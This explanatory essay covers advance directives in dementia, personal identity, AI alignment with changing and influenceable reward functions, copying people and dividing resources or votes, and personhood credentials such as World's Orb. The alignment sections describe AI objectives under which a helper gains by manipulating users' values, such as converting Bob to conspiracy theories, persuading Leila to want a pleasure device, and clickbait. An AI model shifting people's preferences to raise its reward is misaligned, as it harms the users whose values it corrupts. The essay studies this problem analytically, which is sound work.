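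Edith's document is an advance directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that patients leave such instructions for a time when they can no longer make medical decisions. Edith's doctors have to choose between the instructions and what she says now.

### The case for the directive

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argued that respect for autonomy requires doctors to follow a directive like Edith's. He rejected the view that we let people make bad decisions about their own lives because they usually know their own interests best. That view would give the doctors little reason to follow the directive, since Edith at 66 had never had dementia. Dworkin thought it was wrong because we also let people do things they themselves believe are bad for them, such as smoking.

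He prefers what he calls the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack the authority of a competent person's. The directive she wrote while competent still has that authority, because she was deciding what kind of life she wanted to have led.

Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he begs for one. If he is competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled at his decision tomorrow. If the accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin concludes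 that a past decision stands unless the person changes his mind while he is still in charge of his life.

The example is persuasive partly because the deranged Witness, unlike Edith, will recover and have to live with what the doctors did. If the accident had left him permanently confused but cheerful, fewer people would be sure that doctors should let him die while he begged for blood. Dworkin admits his conclusion is austere and that we may find it too inhumane to act on, but he says that if we treat a patient like Edith, we violate her autonomy. His argument also covers only patients who actually decided about such a situation, which most people with dementia never did. Relatives can't invoke the right to autonomy just by saying the patient would have hated to live like this.

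Dworkin later argued that following a directive could also be in a patient's best interests, even if she was as contented as Margo, a woman whose case he discussed. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that this argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. We have experiential interests in things we value because we enjoy them, such as golf for a casual player. Critical interests are those that make our lives worse if they go unmet, and Dworkin generally ranks them higher. If Edith valued independence most, her critical interests may count against three more years in care, however much she likes the garden.

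### The case for the patient in the bed

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, the American law professor Rebecca Dresser (1995) replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. The question extends beyond antibiotics, since the Netherlands allows doctors to give lethal drugs to people with dementia who asked for this in advance. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek, 2022) describes a Dutch Supreme Court verdict that provisionally ended a legal debate about such directives.

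Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, points out that people usually live for years after a dementia diagnosis and often adapt to a life they would once have rejected. Research shows that people often overestimate how unhappy illness or injury would make them. Many patients also forget the values behind their directives and come to care about other things. In *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser warns that a directive could discriminate against the later self.

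Someone who has seen dementia only in films may predict badly how she would feel with it, which is a good reason to distrust her directive. That reason is weaker if Edith nursed her own mother through the disease and wrote that she would refuse treatment even if she seemed happy. She could have predicted her feelings perfectly and still have asked doctors to let her die while she was content. Anyone who objected to following her directive would then have to argue that her present contentment matters more than her earlier plans.

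Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Suppose Edith insists on helping a frail neighbour with his lunch every day because she thinks people ought to look after each other, and gets upset if the staff do it. She seems to be acting on a value, not just enjoying herself. If so, Dworkin's own view gives her present wishes some authority.

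### Whether Edith is one person or two

Dworkin's argument assumes that the woman who signed the directive and the woman with pneumonia are the same person. If they aren't, Edith was controlling somebody else's life when she signed it. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he accepts that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he were wrong. *Descendants and Advance Directives* credits Dresser with first raising the objection that a directive may govern a different person from its author. Allen Buchanan calls it "the slavery argument", and David DeGrazia calls it "the someone-else problem".

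Animalists can dismiss this objection, because the same organism ran the school and now lives in the care home. Psychological theories are harder to apply. Edith could gradually lose nearly all her old memories and still be psychologically continuous with the headteacher. But if her illness has left her with less than half the usual connections from one day to the next, she falls below Parfit's threshold for being strongly connected even to the woman she was yesterday.

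On that view, the patient isn't the person who signed the directive, but she also isn't the person who would recover next week. The reasoning that strips the directive of its authority therefore also implies that she has no stake of her own in getting better, which makes it a poor reason to give her antibiotics.

Dresser's reasons about prediction and adaptation don't depend on Edith having become a different person. One person can misjudge her future and come to care about different things, so these reasons apply whichever theory of identity is right. Dworkin's argument fails if Edith has become a different person, but if she is still the same person, as seems likely, both sides have reasonable arguments.

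### Different relations for different purposes

The doctors may not need a single answer about identity. The philosopher David Shoemaker's *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007) examines how identity relates to moral responsibility, compensation and concern for one's own future. (He is not the Sydney Shoemaker who wrote about brain transplants.) In a 2016 essay, he argued for pluralism, the view that each practical concern depends on its own kind of "ownership". On this view, a past action can be mine because the parts of my will that produced it are still there, even if I lack psychological continuity with the person who did it. A future pain is mine because of a relation that looks more like ordinary psychological continuity.

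Suppose Edith stole from the school's funds at 60 and a careless surgeon damaged her hip at 62. If nothing remains of the motives behind the theft, a pluralist might see little point in blaming her for it now, but could still say that the hospital owes her compensation because she is the one who limps. The nurses should treat her pain whether or not she remembers either event. None of these judgments requires deciding whether she is "the same person" in every sense.

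Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, replies that identity must matter to responsibility and self-concern. When Edith at 66 thought "I shall sign this", "I" referred to the woman deciding, the woman who would later sign and the woman who might live with the results. Theories of personal identity are about whatever "I" refers to, so they must bear on practical reasoning.

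The argument is convincing about ordinary planning. But Gurba makes the claim about the part of life in which someone uses "I" and makes practical decisions, and that part of Edith's life may be over. The argument is also compatible with the pluralist's expectation that identity matters in ordinary cases because it comes with some other relation, such as continuity of mind.

Pluralism would help a carer who can do several things at once. She can ease Edith's pain today and protect the money Edith put aside for her grandchildren. But she can't half-follow the directive, because Edith either gets the antibiotics or doesn't.

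### Reward functions that change

Some AI researchers have put the problem in mathematical form. They usually represent what someone wants as a reward function, and most methods of training an AI to serve people assume that this function stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model has five parts:

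- *s*ₜ, the state of the world at time *t*
- θₜ, the state of the person's mind, including any beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect how she judges things
- *a*ₜ, the AI's action
- *R*_θ, the reward function she has when her mind is in state θ
- a rule that gives the probability of each *s*ₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, given *s*ₜ, θₜ and *a*ₜ

The AI's action *a*ₜ can affect the person's later values, θₜ₊₁, so the AI can change what she wants. A plan that is best by her current values may be terrible by the values she would have later. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no plan is best by all the values she could come to have.

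In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each one after that scores 100. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they happen and plans more than two steps ahead, it will convert him. They point out that the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. A boy might hate his first violin lesson and love all the later ones. An AI can't tell from the mathematics alone whether it is corrupting someone or teaching him.

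### Ten days with a pleasure device

Suppose a helper looks after a woman called Leila for ten days. A day of music is worth 1 to her. The helper also has a pleasure device like the one in AnneMarie's brain, and a day with it is worth 0.2 to Leila. The evening before the first day, the helper could persuade her to value the device at 10 a day. She would still value music at 1.

| What the helper does | Score by her earlier values | Score by her later values |
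|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone with her music | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Persuades her and supplies the device | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI and find a fault in each. Here is what the helper would do with Leila under each objective, assuming her tastes would have stayed the same without the helper.

| Objective | Whose values score each day | Result for Leila | Main fault |
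|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones she has that day | Persuasion | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The ones she has at the end | Persuasion | Ignores any earlier objections, so successful manipulation pays |
| Initial reward | The ones she has at the start | Music | Entrenches those values, and can make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had that day without the AI | Music | Gives up on helping her values develop better than they would have alone, and may still influence her |
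| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has that day, but the AI must not affect how they develop | Music | May allow almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The ones she has now, ignoring everything later | Music, if persuasion takes effect only the next day | Makes the AI less capable, and some manipulation pays at once |
| Privileged reward | The ones the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide which values are correct |
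| ParetoUD | All the ones she could come to have | Music | Often allows only doing nothing |

Under the last objective, ParetoUD, an AI may adopt a plan only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Each possible version of the person can therefore veto a plan. From the plans that pass, the AI chooses one where no alternative scores higher on some of those reward functions without scoring lower on others.

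Under real-time reward, persuading Leila would score higher even if it took eight of the ten days and she enjoyed nothing in that time. The last two days would still score 20, twice as much as ten days of music. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the best average daily reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a real-time AI that plans far enough ahead will always change the person.

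Even a tiny gain can outweigh the misery of the change if it lasts long enough. If the change causes 100 units of misery and raises her enjoyment by 0.001 units a day, the gain matches the misery after 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Prime Intellect had been running people's lives for nearly six hundred years. A helper that planned only a day ahead would not pursue such schemes, but it might pursue others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's reward today but leaves him disappointed with the service afterwards.

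Averaging the two sets of values wouldn't protect Leila either. With equal weights, persuading her scores (2 + 100) ÷ 2 = 51, and leaving her alone scores 10. Leaving her alone would score higher only if her earlier values had more than about 92 per cent of the weight, and that weight would not be enough if the helper could make her want the device ten times as much.

### Freezing, following and vetoing

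Freezing the first set of values saves Leila, and it resembles Kosoy's protocol, which serves the user as she was before the AI could affect her. But this works only because she started with values most of us would prefer. If an advertiser had persuaded her to want the device before the helper arrived, the same rule would score the device at 100. Whenever she grew tired of it, the helper would have a reason to persuade her to want it again.

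Freezing also doesn't stop an AI from changing what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which a man, Derek, longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his original values encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, but the AI keeps him writing because he originally wanted to be a poet.

Following current wishes without planning ahead would get Edith her antibiotics and spare Derek his poems, but it would make promises useless. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who expects to ask for unhealthy food, so for the sake of her health she asks her assistant to refuse all such requests. When she later tells it to forget that and order fast food, an assistant that follows current wishes has to place the order.

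Requiring both versions to approve gives a sensible result for Leila. It rules out the device, which she would reject by her earlier values, but lets the helper install better loudspeakers if they would make music worth 2 a day to her both before and after persuasion. The rule works badly for a gambler who loves betting and doesn't want to stop. He might be deeply grateful a year after giving up, but the rule forbids any attempt to cure him because he would reject it by his present values.

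A worse problem is that ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of Leila that the helper *could* create. If it could talk her into hating music, the version of her that hates music could veto the loudspeakers. A more persuasive AI could create more versions of her, so it would be allowed to do less. Prime Intellect can turn anyone into almost anything, so for nearly every kindness, some possible version of the person would object. A designer could deny the veto to versions that only manipulation would produce, but then the AI has to know what counts as manipulation.

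Whether Edith lives depends on what counts as doing nothing. Giving her antibiotics conflicts with her earlier values and letting her die conflicts with her present ones, so the rule allows only the default. She dies if the default is no treatment, but lives if nurses in her care home give antibiotics to everyone with pneumonia unless somebody stops them. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is difficult to define in practice.

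### How the change came about

The remaining remedy is to ask what caused the change. If Leila came to love the device because the helper lied to her, her new values seem to deserve less weight than if she had tried it at a friend's house and thought it over for a month. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists many ways preferences change. People adapt to what is available, drift, learn, reflect, and sometimes set out to value something new, as when someone practises an art to learn to appreciate it.

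Learning is the easy case. If Leila avoided the device only because she thought it caused cancer, and then finds out that it doesn't, the helper can serve the wishes she would have had if she had known this all along. But if her values change, she is no better informed than before, so the helper has to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this distinction from the researcher Nora Ammann and say it isn't obvious how to draw it.

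The simplest tests fail. A helper that may tell Leila only the truth can still manipulate her by choosing which truths to tell and waiting until she is lonely. If the test is whether she approves of the change afterwards, persuasion passes, because once persuaded she is delighted. If she has to approve of the new values beforehand, the test rules out many changes that people are later glad of, such as when a reluctant father comes to love his child.

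A more promising test is whether Leila approves of the *method* beforehand. She might allow the helper to argue with her openly and play her unfamiliar music, but not to hide its purpose or approach her when she is exhausted. She can judge this without knowing what she will end up wanting. But her answer still depends on her present values, and someone raised under strict control may approve of methods that nobody should use on her.

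Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising anybody's preferences. A good assistant would admit it may be wrong about what Leila values and would leave hard choices to her. It would let her values grow through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. This describes good help well and suits an assistant with limited power, which can often step back. It gives less guidance when the assistant must act and every option favours one version of the person.

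Dementia is such a case. Disease isn't a legitimate way to change anyone's values, so if only the cause mattered, Edith's wish to get better wouldn't count. But she enjoys the garden, and she would be frightened if she couldn't breathe. The cause of a wish can affect how much authority it has over other people, but it doesn't make the suffering less real if they ignore it. So Dresser's argument holds even if Edith's directive expressed her values better than her current wish does.

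### Changing one's mind about kidneys

To judge changes by their causes, a helper would first have to notice them and tell a real change of mind from a careless answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) show how difficult this is. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, based on eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each person completed up to five sessions of 60 choices, about two days apart on average. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

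Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their own usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Somebody who tossed a coin every time would depart from their usual answer only about 34 to 38 per cent of the time, because the less common answer can never make up more than half. On the least stable question, people were therefore roughly halfway between perfect consistency and guessing. Other people may well be less consistent, since these participants kept coming back and paying attention.

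Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient. Their changes weren't all due to carelessness, since they changed their answers more often when the choice was closer by their own standards, when they weighed more of the facts, and when they took longer to decide.

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, but this trend was weak (correlation −0.12) and people differed widely. About 150 participants were steady in both their answers and their models, and about as many were unsteady in both. The steady group relied more and more on whichever fact they considered most important, while the unsteady group kept changing how much weight they gave to different facts.

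This made the choices harder to predict for the AI models the researchers trained. For models trained on one person's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unsteady group than in the steady group. For GPT-2, an old language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. In three of the four sessions tested, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as more questions passed after training. These were small models and the decisions were imaginary, so the exact gaps may differ in current systems. But a better model trained on the same answers would still need a way to select which of two conflicting answers to imitate.

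Keswani and colleagues can't say which changes a model should follow. People who came to rely on a single fact may have worked out what they really thought, in which case the model should go by their later answers, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers are better. People would make the same choices in either case, so the researchers recommend collecting their reasons as well as their decisions.

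Asking for reasons would probably help with the kidney choices, where people can explain themselves and have nothing to hide. It would help less with Leila, who might sincerely repeat the arguments the helper had used to persuade her. Edith may not be able to explain why she wants to get better, but her doctors still have to decide about the antibiotics.

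## If people can be copied, how should help be divided?

Edith's doctors have only one patient to treat, whichever version of her they listen to, but a helper that can copy people may have to provide for several versions of someone at once. Suppose a helper gives out 100 units of food and housing each month, split equally between Ana and Ben, the only two people it serves. Then Ana has it make eight copies of her, each in a body built to match hers. The next month, nine women arrive who all remember collecting 50 units last time.

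### Per head or per original

Under a per-head rule, everyone alive gets an equal share. Each of the ten people gets 10 units, so Ana and her eight copies get 90 in total and Ben gets 10. Under a per-original rule, each person who existed before the copying gets one share, which they split with any copies of themselves. Ben keeps his 50, and Ana and her copies get about 5.6 each.

| Copies Ana makes | Ben, per head | Each Ana, per head | Ben, per original | Each Ana, per original |
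|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |

If a person needs 8 units a month to live, Ana and her eight copies all starve under the per-original rule, while Ben gets six times what he needs. The per-head rule feeds everybody, but only because Ana stopped at eight copies. If she had made 11, each of the 13 people would get 7.7 units, and Ben would starve because of a decision he had no part in.

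Whether the per-head rule encourages copying depends on how Ana thinks of her copies. Making them cuts her own share from 50 units to 10, so she loses if she cares only about her own meals. If she thinks of the copies as herself, or they all want to build the same cathedral, she gains, because she and her copies together get 40 more units than she got alone. Ben can win back half the total by making eight copies too, but that leaves eighteen people with 5.6 units each, which isn't enough to keep any of them alive.

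Both rules also give people a reason to want copies deleted. Under the per-head rule, Ben's share would return to 50 units if all eight copies were deleted. Under the per-original rule, he would gain nothing, but each Ana would gain if the others were deleted, and the last one left would have 50 units.

### Votes

Copying is more tempting when political power is being divided than when food is. Suppose a village of 101 people votes on a dam, with Ana and 39 others in favour and 61 against. If Ana makes 22 copies who agree with her, the dam wins by 62 votes to 61. She would have less food if she shared it with 22 more people, but she loses nothing by sharing the ballot with copies who vote as she does, and she could delete them the day after the count.

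Making the copies share one vote removes the advantage but requires a rule for when they disagree. If five of nine Anas favour the dam and four oppose it, they could cast one whole vote for it by majority, or each cast a ninth of a vote, for a net ninth in favour.

The per-original rule looks less fair as time passes. Identical twins come from a single embryo and get a vote each, and if Ben had eight children, they wouldn't have to share his vote when they grew up. A copy of Ana who has spent thirty years abroad, with her own job and family, is much more like a twin than a way for Ana to vote twice.

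### Paying for a copy before making it

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses these problems for minds that run on computers and could multiply very quickly. If Ana and each of her copies made one new copy a day, there would be 1,024 of them after ten days, and Ben's equal share would be less than a tenth of a unit. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an equal basic income would fall below what a human needs, towards the much smaller amount that keeps a digital mind running. Spending each unit where it did the most good could be even worse for Ben, because the money that keeps him alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

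They suggest testing any restriction by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births. They might issue a fixed number of permits, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs before creating it. If humans could duplicate themselves, anyone who made copies might have to share one vote with them.

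A bond would help both Ben and the copies. Ana has 50 units a month and needs 8 to live. If she must set aside another 8 for each copy in advance, she can make at most five copies, because she and the five copies need 48 units in total. Ben keeps his 50 and nobody starves. However, the bond favours people who are rich, and its size is hard to set when a copy might live for centuries.

It also leaves open what to do if Ana breaks the rule. The extra copies would be hungry, and refusing to feed them would be cruel. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) very tentatively suggests that copies from illegal mass-replication might have less political power than similar minds. This would make illegal copying less worthwhile without letting anyone starve.

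The suggestion seems to conflict with another principle on Bostrom and Shulman's list, that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They reply that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Unequal treatment is reasonable for a limited time, since countries already make newcomers wait before they can vote. If the restriction lasted for life, the copies would be like children who could never become citizens because their parents had crossed a border illegally. A waiting period of some years would still stop anyone from copying herself to win next month's election.

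### Objections and a compromise

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Their first reason for expecting such beings is how fast digital minds can reproduce. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses the strong claim of one super-beneficiary with the combined claim of many ordinary individuals. Copying a person creates more people who can benefit from help, but no single copy enjoys dinner more than a person who was never copied.

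The distinction matters most when the helper can't divide its help. Suppose it can cure either Ben's fatal illness or every Ana's headache. Enough headaches would outweigh his life if claims add up, but if we compare people one at a time, Ben's claim is stronger however many copies Ana makes. Comparing people individually doesn't protect his income, though, because an equal split among ten people still gives him only 10 units.

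*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that the later list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and that it adapts the language of human rights to a world where the basic concepts of human rights won't survive. The objection would have some support if a computer did the calculations that nine Anas had in common only once, and ran them separately only where they differed, because it would then be unclear how many people there were. But nine women with separate bodies are easy to count, and the helper still has to decide how to divide food among them.

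In both works, Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in case digital minds make the world enormously richer. If the aim is to maximise total well-being, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent would be nearly as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything. If output rose from 100 units a month to 10 million, the human share would be 1,000 units, twenty times what Ben had at first. If output stayed at 100, it would be 0.01 units. The compromise therefore depends on growth, and even with great wealth, people would still have to decide who controls the village council.

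The majority would also have to honor the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect it. Designing people to agree with us looks like manipulation, but they reply that whoever builds a new mind has to give it some preferences, because there may be no obvious default. That reply doesn't work for copies of existing people, because the obvious default for a copy of Ana is to want what Ana wants.

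### What a copy inherits

Suppose that before the copying Ana owned a house, owed Ben 18 units, had promised to keep a secret of his, and had stolen a painting. She had also signed a form allowing the helper to delete her copies after a week. What the copies inherit depends partly on whether they must *be* Ana or only be psychologically connected with her, by remembering her decisions and sharing her motives.

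| Before copying | If only the original is Ana and identity decides | If psychological connection is enough |
|---|---|---|
| House | It is hers, and eight women who remember buying it have no home | All nine have a claim |
| Debt of 18 units | She owes it alone | The nine owe it together, 2 units each |
| Promise to keep a secret | It binds only her | It binds all nine |
| Theft | Only she is guilty | All nine share the guilt |
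| Consent to deletion | She signed for other people | Each of them agreed |

The helper can settle some of these questions without deciding who is Ana. Ben should get his 18 units back once. If all nine owed the full debt, he could collect 162 units, and if only the original owed it, she could cancel it by having herself deleted. The helper can avoid both results by attaching the debt to Ana's property, as the law does when someone dies, and collecting it from whoever receives that property. All nine should also keep Ben's secret, because each knows it only because he trusted Ana.

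The house is harder to divide, because it would go to one woman if ownership followed identity but to all nine if it followed connection. Ana could prevent the dispute by signing an agreement about the house before she was copied, and a helper could refuse to copy anyone who hadn't signed one. Some promises can't be divided. If Ana had promised to marry Ben, he would hardly be obliged to marry nine women, and the one he chose might not be the original.

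Bostrom and Shulman give a reason for copies to share responsibility. We hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and two copies may be more alike than one person is at two distant times. A copy of Ana made an hour after the theft remembers planning it and still wants the painting, while Ana at eighty may have forgotten it. David Shoemaker's pluralism about responsibility would probably lead to the same conclusion, since all nine women still have the motives behind the theft.

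Someone who thinks that only the thief can deserve punishment will disagree and would punish only the original. Sentencing all nine to five years each would add up to 45 years in prison for one painting. But a helper whose only goal is to prevent more thefts can keep all nine out of the gallery without deciding who deserves what. If one of the copies steals something after the copying, the other eight are innocent on either view, however tempted they are.

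If the copy says on Friday that she wants to live, she should live, whether or not she is Ana. If she is a new person, Ana had no right to sign away her life. If she is Ana, she consented to the deletion herself, but she can withdraw that consent while she is competent. Even Dworkin, who would hold Edith to her directive, would let Edith withdraw it while she is competent.

If Parfit is right about what matters in survival, how much a willing copy loses by being deleted depends on how closely her mind is connected to those of the remaining copies. Deletion after five minutes would be like taking the sleeping pill in his example, which erases only a short stretch of memory, because eight other women would still have nearly all her memories and plans. After twenty years apart, the others would share too few of them to carry on her life.

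Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent may not be enough to protect copies, because an unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet the demand for compliant workers. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to work for bare subsistence and be deleted every evening. An employer could fill a factory with a million copies of that person. Every worker would have consented, even though 999 in 1,000 people would have refused the job.

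### One person with many accounts

On the internet, Ana can already get nine votes without copying herself, by opening nine accounts. A fake account that poses as an independent person is called a sockpuppet, and using many identities to manipulate a system is a Sybil attack. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about its rules for internet providers, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. It works in five steps.

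1. Ana shows an issuer, such as a government or a company, that she is a person and that it hasn't given her a credential before. Usually some of the evidence comes from the offline world, such as a visit or a passport.
2. The issuer gives her a digital credential, which she can keep on her phone, and stores as little information about her as possible.
3. When a forum asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she has a valid credential without revealing which one.
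4. The forum also receives a pseudonym for her that works only there. If she tries to open a second account, it can recognise that she already has one. A dating site receives a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't link them even if they compare records with the issuer.
5. The credential expires, or Ana has to confirm from time to time that she still holds it, so that a thief can't use it for ever.

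The design relied on AI being unable, in 2024, to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. Adler and colleagues wanted several competing issuers, so that no single one had too much power. If a forum accepted five issuers, Ana could open five accounts but no more. People could still lend or sell their credentials, and anyone without one might lose access to services.

Ana could also use her credential to vouch for AI agents that act for her. A website could then tell that nine agents bidding in an auction all belonged to one person, without learning her name. The site would in effect apply the per-original rule and give the nine agents one share among them.

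The largest such system Adler and colleagues mention was Worldcoin, now called World, which had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Sam Altman, who co-founded it, runs OpenAI, where several of the paper's authors worked, though the paper says it doesn't endorse any particular system. World's device, the Orb, photographs a person's iris, and the system turns the image into an anonymous identifier (Zonebourse, *Sam Altman veut scanner vos yeux pour sauver Internet des IA*). People can get a lower level of verification from the chip in an identity card or from a selfie.

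By its third anniversary in July 2026, World claimed more than 39 million users, including over 18 million verified by the Orb, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*. Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign were among the companies using it. In October, EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reported that the full "Proof of Human" still required an Orb. The people verified by the Orb make up only about 0.2 per cent of humanity, so a helper that served only them would turn nearly everyone away.

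### What the Orb counts

Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being and take no position on whether an AI could be a person in the moral sense. World uses something close to the body view to decide who is human, because enrolling with an Orb requires a living human eye. But the scan happens only once, so a website can later check that a verified human's credential is in use, but not whether the same body is still holding the phone. If Ana died, her sister might be able to keep using Ana's credential. If Ana gave up her body, as people do in Williams's novel, she could keep her credential even though she could no longer apply for one.

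World is trying to strengthen later checks. MPost's *Introducing The New World ID* describes a "human continuity" feature, which is meant to recognise the same verified individual each time. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World's new tools for banks include liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera.

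Even at enrolment, the Orb compares the patterns in people's irises, which isn't exactly the same as counting bodies. Identical twins have different irises, so each can get a credential. Ana's copies have bodies built to match hers, so if their irises matched too, the system would reject all eight as already enrolled. It would count one person where an animalist would count nine living women. If the helper had given each copy different irises, all nine could enrol, and Ben would be back to 10 units a month.
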